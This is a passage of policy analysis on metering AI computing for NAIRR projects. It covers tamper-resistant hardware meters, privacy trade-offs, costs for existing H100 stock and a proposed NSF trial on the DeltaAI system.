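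Better identity checks would help inspectors find one group that was using several clouds, but not a cloud company that was itself cheating, because a company such as Microsoft already knows its own identity.

### Meters the operator can't alter

Tamper-resistant meters, such as the receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would address this because the operator could not change what they recorded. For NAIRR projects, a meter that recorded only the amount of computing would reveal less than a job log with names and times. If it also had to distinguish training from other work, it would need to collect more data, and the privacy problem would return.

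These designs are not ready. Companies had also already bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and replacing them would be extremely expensive. Inspectors would need devices that attach to existing machines, or would have to wait years for the old chips to wear out. Meanwhile, a cheater could use chips without meters.

A rule that covered only NAIRR projects would probably backfire. Companies might offer a few metered machines and keep researchers off the rest, or stop donating. To cover all of the companies' machines, Congress would have to require meters in every large data center, or the Commerce Department would need clear authority to make meters a condition of selling advanced chips.

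NSF could first test the meters on a machine it pays for, such as DeltaAI in Illinois. The center already reports its jobs, so engineers could compare the meters' figures with a separate log. NSF could write the trial into its next award without a new law. If the meters failed, they might delay some research on one system, but NSF would learn of the failure before anyone asked Microsoft to install them on two million chips.
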